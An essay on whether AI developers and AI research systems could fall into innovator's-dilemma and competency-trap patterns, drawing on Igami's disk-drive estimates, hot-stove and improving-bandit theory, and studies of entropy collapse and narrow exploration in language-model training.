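In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) tried to measure these motives in the industry that Christensen had studied, and found that cannibalization can explain at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. A draft of the paper, Igami (2013), describes the method in detail but gives somewhat different estimates.

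The data came from annual trade reports on the world's disk drive makers. Across all changes in disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years after the entrants. Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes were used in desktop computers and competed directly. This part of the data has 259 entries, each covering one firm in one year.

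Igami used structural estimation, in which a researcher writes down a model of how firms decide, then looks for the values that make the model's firms behave most like the real ones. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes of drive. He then used those estimates to calculate the profit a firm could expect from making either size or both, for any number of competitors. In the model, an incumbent chooses each year whether to leave the industry, continue making only the old drives, or pay a one-off cost to add the new ones. A potential entrant chooses whether to pay a one-off cost to enter. Each firm considers what its rivals are likely to do. Igami then searched for the one-off costs that best fitted the firms' actual choices.

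Igami used the fitted model to simulate the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. The table gives the results from Igami's draft. The gap is the difference between the percentage of entrants and the percentage of incumbents that had adopted the new size, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization: each incumbent becomes two independent firms, one for each size | 5.3 |
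| No preemption: firms ignore their own influence on what rivals do | 16.5 |
| No cost difference: incumbents and entrants pay the same to adopt | 51.7 |

Cannibalization accounts for about half of the gap in these simulations, and without preemption the gap would have been 59 per cent wider. In the fitted model, preemption mattered as demand was about to take off in 1988, when an incumbent's annual chance of switching rose to 37 per cent. The chance then fell to 1 per cent, because a dozen firms were already making the new drives and a thirteenth could not expect to recover its costs.

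The estimated one-off cost was $1.99 billion for an incumbent and $4.60 billion for an entrant. If incumbents had been slow because they were bad at making new drives, their estimated cost should have been high. It was lower than the entrants', so many of the incumbents probably delayed because waiting was more profitable. This is evidence against incompetence as the only cause, though it may still have been present. The entrant's figure includes the cost of setting up a business, and Igami estimates that a firm could recover about $4 billion by leaving the industry. Subtracting that sum leaves an entrant's cost of only $0.6 billion, so entrants may have been better at innovation itself. The incumbents' experience may also have outweighed considerable bureaucratic slowness.

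A structural estimate cannot show that firms reasoned as they do in the model. Igami assumed that firms foresaw demand and production costs perfectly and valued a dollar of next year's profit at 88 cents. At 82 cents, the lowest value Igami reports, the estimated cost is higher for incumbents than for entrants. Igami also could not calculate margins of error for these costs.

The estimate also cannot separate cannibalization from customer dependence, because every firm in the model sells to the same pool of buyers. In the data, a firm that cancelled a project because IBM did not want it looks the same as a firm that cancelled it to protect old sales. The 57 per cent is therefore the share cannibalization could explain if firms calculated as the model assumes, and it does not prove Christensen wrong about Seagate.

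The evidence for both explanations also comes largely from one industry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers had seldom tested Christensen's theory, and that his original work dealt mainly with disk drives. The mechanisms could well operate elsewhere, but there is no reason to expect them in the same proportions among AI developers.

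### AI developers as sellers

If AI systems had replaced everyone at Seagate, IBM would still have wanted larger capacities, and the old drives would still have been profitable. Customer dependence and the replacement effect would disappear only if nobody was selling anything. For example, a government-run AI research system that improved its own methods and sold nothing would have no customers to follow and no sales to protect, although it would still depend on the government for its budget.

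A commercial developer can avoid customers' objections to its best system by keeping that system for its own research, but the replacement effect would remain. The developer would still have to compare its profits with and without the improved system. This effect does not depend on customers' objections. Arrow's original case was a cheaper way of making an existing product, which customers might never notice.

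Copying the system would not help either. In Igami's simulation without cannibalization, each incumbent becomes two firms, each maximizing only its own profits. If a developer forked its research system and told one copy to ignore the old product's sales, the developer would still own both copies and would count the lost sales when deciding whether to release what that copy had made.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is a useful test of how much power customers have over an AI developer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to a newer model, and preferred GPT-4o's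 conversational style.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision when users objected. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Some users were still campaigning to save it in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights so that it would not have to keep running the model itself.

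Customers got OpenAI to change its decision about GPT-4o within a day, but they kept the old model for only about six more months. OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5 and released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 before retiring GPT-4o for good. Customers had a much larger effect at Seagate, where their lack of interest ended work on the new product.

Customers also influence what developers improve. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which benchmarks do not always capture. This is sensible, as it was for drive makers to give minicomputer makers more capacity each year. It would become a problem if a better method at first produced worse results on the things customers notice. Suppose researchers build a new type of model that could eventually do far better science but for now writes clumsily and makes more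 mistakes in everyday code. If the developer tests it with current subscribers, they will probably show little interest, as IBM did with Seagate's new drive. Outsiders would seldom hear of projects dropped for this reason, so a steady stream of new models is weak evidence that it never happens.

### Retirement policies

OpenAI's model retirements do not suggest that it is anxious to protect old products. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after it retired GPT-4o. Large organizations can keep some older models, but only for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

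Companies that build their own software on OpenAI's models usually reach them through its programming interface (API), where old models last longer, but OpenAI has been retiring models there too. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) said in advance that the shutdown would include versions that customers had trained further for their own purposes. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) later confirmed that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

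Developers rarely delete the AI models they retire. Caswell (2026) found in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that some retired models keep running behind the scenes and that at least one company keeps its old models in storage. A developer that regrets retiring a model can therefore often bring it back, as OpenAI did in August 2025. This makes replacing an AI model less risky than closing a factory.

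Subscriptions probably weaken the replacement effect as well. A ChatGPT subscriber pays for the service, whichever models it includes, so a new model can replace the old one without ending those payments. Old models also take up computing power that the developer could use for something else. But retirements come after the new model has been developed, so they don't show how much the developer would have spent on developing it if its existing profits had been secure.

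### Competition between laboratories

Competition gives AI developers a strong reason to replace their own products. When several laboratories are working on similar models, each must expect a rival to release something better soon. In the formula 20 + 80p, p is then close to 1, so an incumbent has nearly as much to gain as an entrant. Competition also lowers the profit on existing models, so developers have less to protect.

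This pressure would weaken if one laboratory moved far ahead, as some people expect to happen in an intelligence explosion. Because the leader would have less to fear from rivals, p would fall, and the leader might slow down just when it was most able to go fast. But this depends on the size of the next improvement. If the old product earns 80 and the next system would earn 1,000 by opening new markets, even a leader with no rivals would gain 920. The replacement effect discourages moderate improvements much more than very large ones, so it gives little reason to expect a leader to pass up a dramatic advance.

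Competition does not weaken customer dependence in the same way, and may strengthen it. Subscribers who lose a favourite model can switch to another laboratory, which gives the developer good reason to restore the model within a day. A laboratory competing for revenue may also be less willing to spend years on a method that nobody yet wants to buy. Public shareholders who look mainly at the next quarter's revenue will prefer projects with customers, while those who fear that a rival will overtake the company may support a longer-term project. Companies that use AI but do not develop it also face commercial pressure. For example, managers may be unwilling to change an AI-run strategy that is making money.

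A method that one laboratory neglects can still succeed at another, much as Conner succeeded with the drive that Seagate had cancelled. But an entrant needs enough money to try it. Conner started with help from Compaq, its main customer, which invested $30 million. An entrant that needed billions of dollars of computing power would have fewer possible backers, and if those backers already bought AI models, they might want the same things as the incumbents' customers.

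## Why learning from one's own choices favours the familiar method

Even a laboratory with patient owners, no customers and no office politics would have to learn which methods work best, mainly by using them, and it could not use them all equally. Learning this way is enough to favour the methods it already knows, whether people or AI systems do the work.

### How practice creates the trap

Levitt and March described a loop in which practice improves a method's results, and better results lead to more use. Whether a better method can replace the familiar one depends on how fast skill with the better method grows.

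Suppose an old method yields 10 units of output per use. A new method yields 5 on its first use and one more each time, until it levels off at 14. Over its first five uses it falls short of the old method by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, a total of 15. It matches the old method on the sixth use and exceeds it on the seventh, but it does not make up the total shortfall until the twelfth.

An organization that compares first results will see 5 for the new method against 10 for the familiar one and drop the new method. One that waits for ten uses and compares averages will see 9.5 against 10 and also drop it, although the new method would by then be yielding 14. Waiting helps only if the organization also looks at how the results are changing.

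Staying with the old method is sometimes right. If the organization will do the job only eleven more times, the new method will yield 109 in total and the old one 110. Staying is a trap only if the work goes on long enough for the new method, with practice, to yield more in total.

If skill with the new method grows by 2 per use instead of 1, the accumulated shortfall never exceeds 9, and the new method makes it up on the seventh use. Fast learning within a new method therefore lowers the risk of a trap. Fast switching among methods raises the risk, because an organization that gives up a new method after two uses abandons it before it has made up the shortfall.

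AI agents could be fast both at learning new methods and at moving resources between methods, so their speed alone does not show whether they would be trapped more or less often than firms. A bad first attempt matters little to an agent that masters a new tool in two attempts. A new line of research takes longer to mature, and a system that moved computing power every hour to whatever had just worked best would cut such research off early.

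The loop also depends on practice accumulating somewhere. A model with fixed weights does not improve through use alone, but its developer may train it on the results of its own work or give it a growing library of procedures. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes such libraries for AI agents that write software, and warns that an organization with a very full library may fall into a competency trap. One suggested safeguard is that agents fall back on their own general reasoning when the library has no entry for a task. This does not help with the typical trap, in which the library already has an adequate procedure and nobody looks for a better one. Another suggestion is to give agents more freedom in low-risk work, where they could try alternatives to an existing procedure with little risk of harm.

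### The hot stove effect

The worked example leaves out luck. When results vary by chance, learners have a further reason to reject unfamiliar methods, which Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* recounts, the cat sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. A learner who has bad luck with an option avoids it and so never gets the results that would correct the first impression, whereas one who has good luck keeps using the option and soon learns its real value.

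The effect also occurs when the learner tries an option less after bad results instead of avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an option whose results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two results average +1, ten more results, which will average about zero, bring the overall average down to about 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more result brings it up only to about −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later results correct a bad start less. Across many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with one that is too low.

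The bias grows with the variability of the results. If the standard deviation is 5, the average estimate falls to −0.705. New methods often give more variable results than familiar ones, so the bias against them is likely to be larger.

These learners calculate their averages correctly, but they trust a small sample as much as a large one. A Bayesian learner avoids that mistake by starting with a reasonable expectation and changing it only as far as the evidence justifies. Denrell proved that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average even when they sample in this lopsided way. Most of them are still too pessimistic. In one simulation, 57.7 per cent concluded that their option was worse than average, although only half of the options were. The errors cancelled out because the pessimists had seen few results and held mild opinions, while the optimists had seen many and held stronger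 ones.

The hot stove effect therefore does not depend on human psychology. A learner can avoid it by fixing the number of trials in advance, but must then keep testing obviously bad options. The bias also fades as trials accumulate. An AI developer can repeat a small experiment thousands of times, so the effect should matter most for experiments too expensive to repeat, such as very large training runs.

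### Why an optimal learner has the same bias

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) showed that the bias persists even when a learner has the foresight to allow for new methods starting badly. In the paper's model, a learner chooses among options whose payoffs change with practice. Some start high and decline, while others start low and improve, and both kinds have the same expected value. The learner looks ahead and follows the best possible strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation, but it still learns to prefer the options that start well.

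The cause is the same uneven correction of errors as in the hot stove effect. The learner keeps using an option that starts well and so discovers its decline, but often abandons one that starts badly before it improves. Denrell calls the result a rational "competency trap".

An invented example shows how a sensible policy can have this effect. A laboratory does ten kinds of work, and for each it has a familiar method that yields 10 per project. It has also tried an unfamiliar method once for each kind of work, in a pilot project, and has two projects of each kind left to do. From long experience it knows that the ten unfamiliar methods follow these patterns:

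| Pattern | Number of methods | Pilot | Next project | Last project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast starter | 2 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Late bloomer | 2 | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Dud | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After the pilots, the laboratory cannot tell which of the eight slow starters are late bloomers and which are duds. It could find out by using each one once more. A late bloomer would yield 29 over the two remaining projects. A dud would yield 4 on the first, and the laboratory would then return to the familiar method for 10, making 14. Only two of the eight are late bloomers, so the average is 17.75, less than the 20 from using the familiar method for both projects. The laboratory should therefore drop all eight. It should use each fast starter for one more project and then return to the familiar method, for a total of 22.

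Late bloomers and fast starters both yield 33 over three projects, but late bloomers yield more of it after the pilots. The laboratory drops them and never learns how much they would have yielded. Given what it knew, this was still the better choice, because testing all eight slow starters would have yielded 142 from the remaining projects, while dropping them yields 160.

So an optimal policy can be biased without being wasteful. Denrell and Le Mens's result does not imply that a learner could do better by ignoring bad starts, or that it will reject every late bloomer. If the laboratory had four projects of each kind left and late bloomers went on yielding 17, a second trial would be worth running. But the result counts against the hope that better reasoning alone would make an AI system immune. Sceptics can point to it as a cause that AI systems share with firms, though a system that passes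 over some late bloomers can still improve quickly by other methods.

### What no learner can guarantee

The laboratory in the example knew the possible patterns and how common they were. Real researchers often do not know how far a new method will improve, and mathematicians have studied how much reward a learner can lose by not knowing this. They use a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward. In the "improving" version, an option's reward grows as the learner picks it more often. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) lists as examples developing new technologies and choosing a research area.

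*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) describes a case with two options. Both start at zero and improve at the same rate, but one stops improving halfway through the available time. Suppose the learner has 100 turns. The better option reaches a reward of 1 on its hundredth use, while the other levels off at 1/2 after 50 uses. Using only the better option would earn about 50 in total, but nobody can tell the two apart until the worse one levels off.

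A learner may happen to practise the worse option and discover this only at the halfway point. Keeping it will bring the total to about 37.5, while switching will bring it to only about 25, because the learner has to start from zero with the better option. Giving each option 50 turns to compare them fairly also brings in about 25. After that much practice, the learner does best to keep the worse option.

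*Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) proves a general limit of this kind. It defines a learner's loss as the gap between its total reward and the total it could have had with full knowledge of the options. Good algorithms can make the average loss per turn shrink towards zero when options do not change, but no algorithm can guarantee this when options improve with use, even if each option improves by less and less and luck plays no part. For any algorithm and any large number of turns, there is a pair of options on which the learner loses at least roughly 1/64 of the maximum reward per turn. The learner cannot know in advance whether an option that looks worse will improve, so it risks losing reward whether it tries that option or ignores it.

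This worst-case limit applies to a superintelligent learner as much as to an office manager. With k options, even an algorithm that makes some choices at random may get only about 1/√k of what the best option offers, or about a tenth with a hundred options, ignoring a constant factor. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) call the known guarantees somewhat pessimistic in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*. They show that a learner can do better by using data from similar problems to choose its algorithm, provided the options improve regularly enough.

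AI developers may have an advantage over most firms here. A developer with records of thousands of training runs can estimate how a run with a given start usually continues, and an AI system can study far more such records than a manager can. The advantage will be smallest for a method so new that no earlier case resembles it.

### Three forms of short-sightedness

Levinthal and March describe three things that learning organizations tend to overlook, which they call forms of myopia: distant times, distant places and failures.

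Organizations neglect the long term because practice improves what they already do, and each improvement makes the search for something better seem less urgent. Ford became so specialized in making the Model T cheaply that it had to shut down its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A. An AI system that puts its effort where results come soonest would also tend to neglect the long term. Its developer could reward later results instead, but would have to wait for them to learn whether the system had chosen well.

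Distant places are the parts of a larger system beyond the learner's own surroundings. A firm that explores bears the losses from its own failures, while other firms can copy its successes. Each firm may therefore prefer to wait for the others to explore, and the industry as a whole explores too little. The problem arises because the firms are separately owned, so competing AI laboratories would have it too. It should be smaller within one laboratory, because a single budget can fund exploration that benefits all of the laboratory's systems.

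Learners settle into activities they are good at, so they see few failures and expect too much success in other fields. Rare events also distort judgement. Levinthal and March suggest that nuclear safety workers become overconfident because they hardly ever see an accident, while scientists underestimate their chance of a major discovery because they hardly ever see one. A research agent that learned only from its own experiments could underestimate its chances in the same way. Its developer can keep a full record of failed experiments, which many firms don't do, but the record cannot include a rare success that has not happened yet.

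More exploration does not always help, because an organization can also fall into what Levinthal and March call a failure trap, in which it keeps replacing one new idea with another. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. In the worked example, an organization that tried a different new method every time would get only 5 per use, which is worse than staying with the old method. To escape a competency trap, an organization has to choose a few new methods and practise them for long enough to judge them.

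### AI agents that choose business models

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, applies similar reasoning to firms that let AI agents choose their strategies. Each agent has a list of possible business models, possibly trillions long, and a set of theories about the results each would produce. In every period, the agent picks the business model with the best forecast over a fixed number of future periods, then observes the result and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

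Some assumptions favour the agents by design. The agents have as much computing power as they need, the correct theory is always among those they consider, and the rules that link strategies to results never change. But each agent sees results only for the business model it chose, and it cannot add to its own list.

The main theorem is that such a market eventually reaches an approximately self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent acts on its forecasts and its observations agree with them. An agent's forecasts are then accurate for the strategies it uses but may be badly wrong for those it has never tried, and nothing it observes will correct those errors.

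The paper illustrates this with two firms that make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and an agent for each firm chooses whether to produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. At first, both agents expect a profit of 837 from the lowest output, 778 from the middle one and 534 from the highest. Both choose the lowest and typically earn about 1,013, so they have no reason to change. A firm that produced 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5 would typically earn 1,125, but its agent still expects 778 and never tries that output. Prices therefore stay high without any agreement or threat between the firms.

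This is an odd example of a trap, because the false beliefs help both firms, at their customers' expense. If both produced 30 units, each would typically earn only 900. The theorem shows that untested beliefs can keep a market at an outcome, but not whether that outcome will be good or bad for the firms.

According to the paper, agents will probably settle into a small set of business models long before they have tried everything on their lists. The firms can still innovate in other ways. For example, a firm's business model might be to research and launch new products, each of which wins about half its market. An outsider might never notice that the firm's strategy had stopped changing. An AI research system could similarly lock itself into one broad approach and still progress rapidly by making large improvements within it, at least until the approach stops yielding them.

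In the model, a human manager can break the lock-in by finding a business model that is not on the agent's list. The manager will do so only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

The left side is the expected gain. η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the yearly saving from the new business model, and δ is the present value of a dollar received next year. The market takes d years to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to comfortable profits instead of turning to fierce competition. The right side contains the cost of the search, K, the expected loss from disruption and rivals' reactions, φ, and a share of V, the value of carrying on as before.

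Suppose the search has an even chance of success and would save 20 a year, with δ = 0.9, d = 2 and ω = 0.75. The expected gain is 40.5. If K and φ add up to 30 and carrying on as before is worth 100, the right side is 39.5 and the manager goes ahead. If carrying on is worth 200, the right side is 49 and the manager leaves the strategy alone, because the more profitable firm has more to lose by taking the same opportunity.

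V appears on the right because the firm in this model gives up its existing profits for the d years the market takes to resettle. That may be realistic for a firm that changes its whole strategy. An AI developer can usually keep its current system in service while it tests a new method, so it would lose much less. It would still have to pay for the test, and it might fear its rivals' reaction.

### Which assumptions matter

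The assumption that agents see results only for what they chose is less realistic for AI developers than for the agents in the model, because developers read one another's research and can test many published methods. In the two-firm example, one reliable report of what happens at an output of 30 would correct the false forecast.

An experiment with people, *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, suggests how much it helps to see the results of options not chosen. The options changed in value over time, and people adapted less well to improvements than to declines. When they saw results only for their own choices, they picked the better option 44 per cent of the time after an improvement and 67 per cent after a decline. When they also saw the results of the other options, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The extra information cut the gap from 23 percentage points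 to 12, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. The rest of the gap may come from something about human attention or expectations, in which case AI systems need not share it.

Other learners can supply missing results too. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites earlier suggestions that the hot stove effect might shrink when learners' choices depend on one another. Copies of an AI system could share everything they find. But learners can report only on methods that at least one of them has practised, so if every laboratory drops a method after a bad start, there will be no good results to read about. A laboratory that learns of a rival's success will know that the method is worth practising, but unless it can copy the rival's skill, it will still have to get through the early losses.

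The assumption that only humans can widen the list of options is even weaker. The paper bases it on five abilities in which people surpassed AI systems, including causal reasoning, learning from few examples and setting their own goals. The research it cites for these gaps dates from 2024 or earlier and is poor evidence about the AI systems of late 2026. The paper leaves open whether the human advantage will last. It also notes that people control the lists in present systems, but that is because of the permissions agents are given, and a developer could let an agent add its own options.

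Giving agents the ability to invent new strategies would not be enough to prevent lock-in. In the two-firm example, the neglected strategy was on the list from the beginning, and the agent ignored it because its forecast for that strategy was too low. An agent would also ignore a strategy it had invented if it gave that strategy a low forecast. The manager in the model breaks the lock-in partly by putting new strategies into practice regardless of what the agent would have recommended. A developer could get a similar effect by requiring an AI system to spend part of its budget on options it expects to be worse, though in most cases the system would be right about them and the money would be lost. Measurements would be needed to show whether trained models narrow their search in this way.

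The theorem also puts no limit on how long lock-in takes. The market settles after some finite time, but with trillions of options that time could be very long. The sceptics' argument requires AI systems to stall before they become far more capable than people. A system that settled on one approach after a thousand rounds of improvement would be consistent with the theorem, but an intelligence explosion might already have happened by then.

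## How AI systems narrow their own search

A language model can narrow its search during training, and also later, when its weights are fixed and it has to choose what to try next. Researchers have measured both and found many models that try fewer things than they could. A competency trap in the strict sense is harder to demonstrate, because the experiment has to include a neglected method that would become the better one with practice.

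### Training on successful answers

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that passed. Because this training uses only answers the model writes, it can't directly reinforce any others.

Suppose a model solves one type of problem by method A with probability p and by method B otherwise, and the methods currently succeed at rates a and b. In the simplest form of this training, the average push towards A at each step is proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b). If A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, the model moves towards A, even if practice could have raised B to 90 per cent. The move is also hard to undo, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 to about 0.01 as the probability of B falls from 10 per cent to 1 per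 cent. If B later became the better method, the model would at first return to it only about a ninth as fast as it would have from 10 per cent.

Researchers track this concentration with entropy, a measure of how widely a model's choices are spread. For a single choice, it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Two equally likely options give 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. A model that always makes the same choice has an entropy of zero. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in the model's answers.

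Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in a model's entropy to near zero during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case in which entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 training steps. The model was supposed to write code edits several lines long, but it ended up writing about four tokens. Hardly any of its attempts had earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. This was a breakdown rather than a competency trap, because the model had not become good at anything.

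More often, entropy falls while the model improves. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last two-thirds of the run accounted for less than 7 per cent of the improvement.

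The scores closely followed the formula R = −a·eᴴ + b, where R is the score, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues could use the first 36 steps of a run to predict the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

A good fit does not show that lost entropy causes the plateau, since a model might run out of alternatives and of things to learn at the same time. Runs in which the researchers kept entropy up are better evidence. They had worked out that entropy falls when an already likely answer earns more than the average reward, and rises when an unlikely answer does, so they added a penalty that held back changes to the tokens most responsible for the fall, at most about one token in 500. With the penalty, the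 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 45.8 without it. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 38.6 to 40.6. The penalty takes only a few lines of code, and the training library verl includes a recipe for it.

This comes closer to a competency trap. With the same starting model and problems, training that preserved more variety produced a better model, so ordinary training probably gave the model too little practice with some useful methods. The experiment did not identify those methods, but it does show that a developer can correct part of the problem by changing the training rule.

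More entropy is not always better. Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no clear relation to the model's scores. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy also falls when a model stops making errors or writing unnecessary words, so a fall in overall entropy may reflect these improvements, the loss of valid alternatives, or both.

Crude remedies therefore tend to work poorly. Rewarding entropy everywhere can make a model more likely to write improbable tokens, according to *PAEC* (2026), which instead adds entropy only where the reasoning might branch. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random, but *STARE* (2026) notes that this only delays the collapse. Some of the narrowing comes from the training algorithm itself. Common algorithms limit how far one training step can change a probability, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High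 Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the upper limit reduces entropy while the lower one increases it.

### Sharpening or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, which is called sharpening. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model (before reinforcement learning) has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model about 10. With nine attempts, the base model solves about 61, and with 64 it solves nearly all of them.

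*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clear case of sharpening. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model succeeded in 23.5 per cent of single random attempts, and it solved all 29 problems when given up to 64 attempts at each. Short training mainly taught the model to present its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

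Much of the dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the trained model did. In another experiment, training raised a model's single-attempt score on its training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but reduced the share it could solve in 256 attempts.

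Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test and found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems. Lost entropy can therefore explain only part of the result.

This is mostly reduced variety rather than a competency trap, because the trained model does better on a normal attempt. The problems it can no longer solve are closer to a trap, because the base model had a method that sometimes worked on them. Training can turn occasional success into reliable success, as it did on the 29 school problems, but nobody has shown that the lost methods would have improved this way.

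Training can neglect new methods of reasoning because very hard problems provide little feedback. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about 92 per cent of the time. A widely used algorithm scores each answer against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing when all eight fail equally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models therefore learn least from the problems that most need new reasoning. It proposes adding outside structure, in the form of a curriculum, so that the model begins to get useful rewards.

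Other replies attribute sharpening to the training that came before reinforcement learning. In the experiments of *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), sharpening appeared when a model was first trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning directly followed an early stage of training on general text, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Training on solutions cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped that step in their mathematics experiments and still found sharpening. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal which abilities a model has lost.

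A different algorithm may help too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies, which test small random changes to a model's weights, preserve a wider range of solutions than a standard reinforcement learning method. A model can also learn from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each had. The most capable model can't use this remedy because it has no stronger model to learn from.

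By late 2026 the dispute had therefore become largely about the conditions under which training adds new abilities. Short training mostly sharpens existing abilities, while longer training, a better choice of problems or an earlier starting point can sometimes add new ones. The largest models that Yue and colleagues tested were far smaller than today's leading models, so their results do not show how much the biggest training runs add. Sharpening alone can also be a large improvement. A research agent that finds the right answer once in 64 attempts is of little use if checking each answer takes a week, but a reliable one could speed up research considerably.

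### Choosing between uncertain options

Models also search narrowly when their weights are fixed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to plan laboratory experiments. In one of seven broadly similar tasks, a model had to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of ingredients, concentration and temperature. It chose five combinations per round for ten rounds and saw the recorded result of each.

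The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, yet they mostly chose combinations close to those they had already tested. When a model had no statistical tool, its stated intention to explore did not correlate with how unusual its choices were. Explicit instructions to explore had no effect. The models also changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, so they were not holding on to their first beliefs.

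Akke and colleagues concluded that the list of past results in the prompt kept the models close to those results. To test this, they removed the list and let the models learn from the results only through a statistical tool. The models then explored about as much as a standard statistical method that takes uncertainty into account.

Exploring more did not reliably improve the models' scores, so staying close to past results was sometimes a reasonable strategy. But in one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst). Neglecting a better option is half of a competency trap. The other half, a familiar option that improves with use, is missing here because a ligand does not work better for having been used before.

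Misleading names can also stop a model from exploring. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had models choose repeatedly among three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points. A model could therefore find the best option by trying each one once. With meaningless labels, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about 15 per cent of the maximum possible loss, matching UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has tried less often. When the researchers labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3's losses rose to between 71 and 90 per cent, depending on the story used to present the task, while Gemini's never exceeded 27 per cent. A research agent might similarly ignore a good method because its name resembles that of a failed one.

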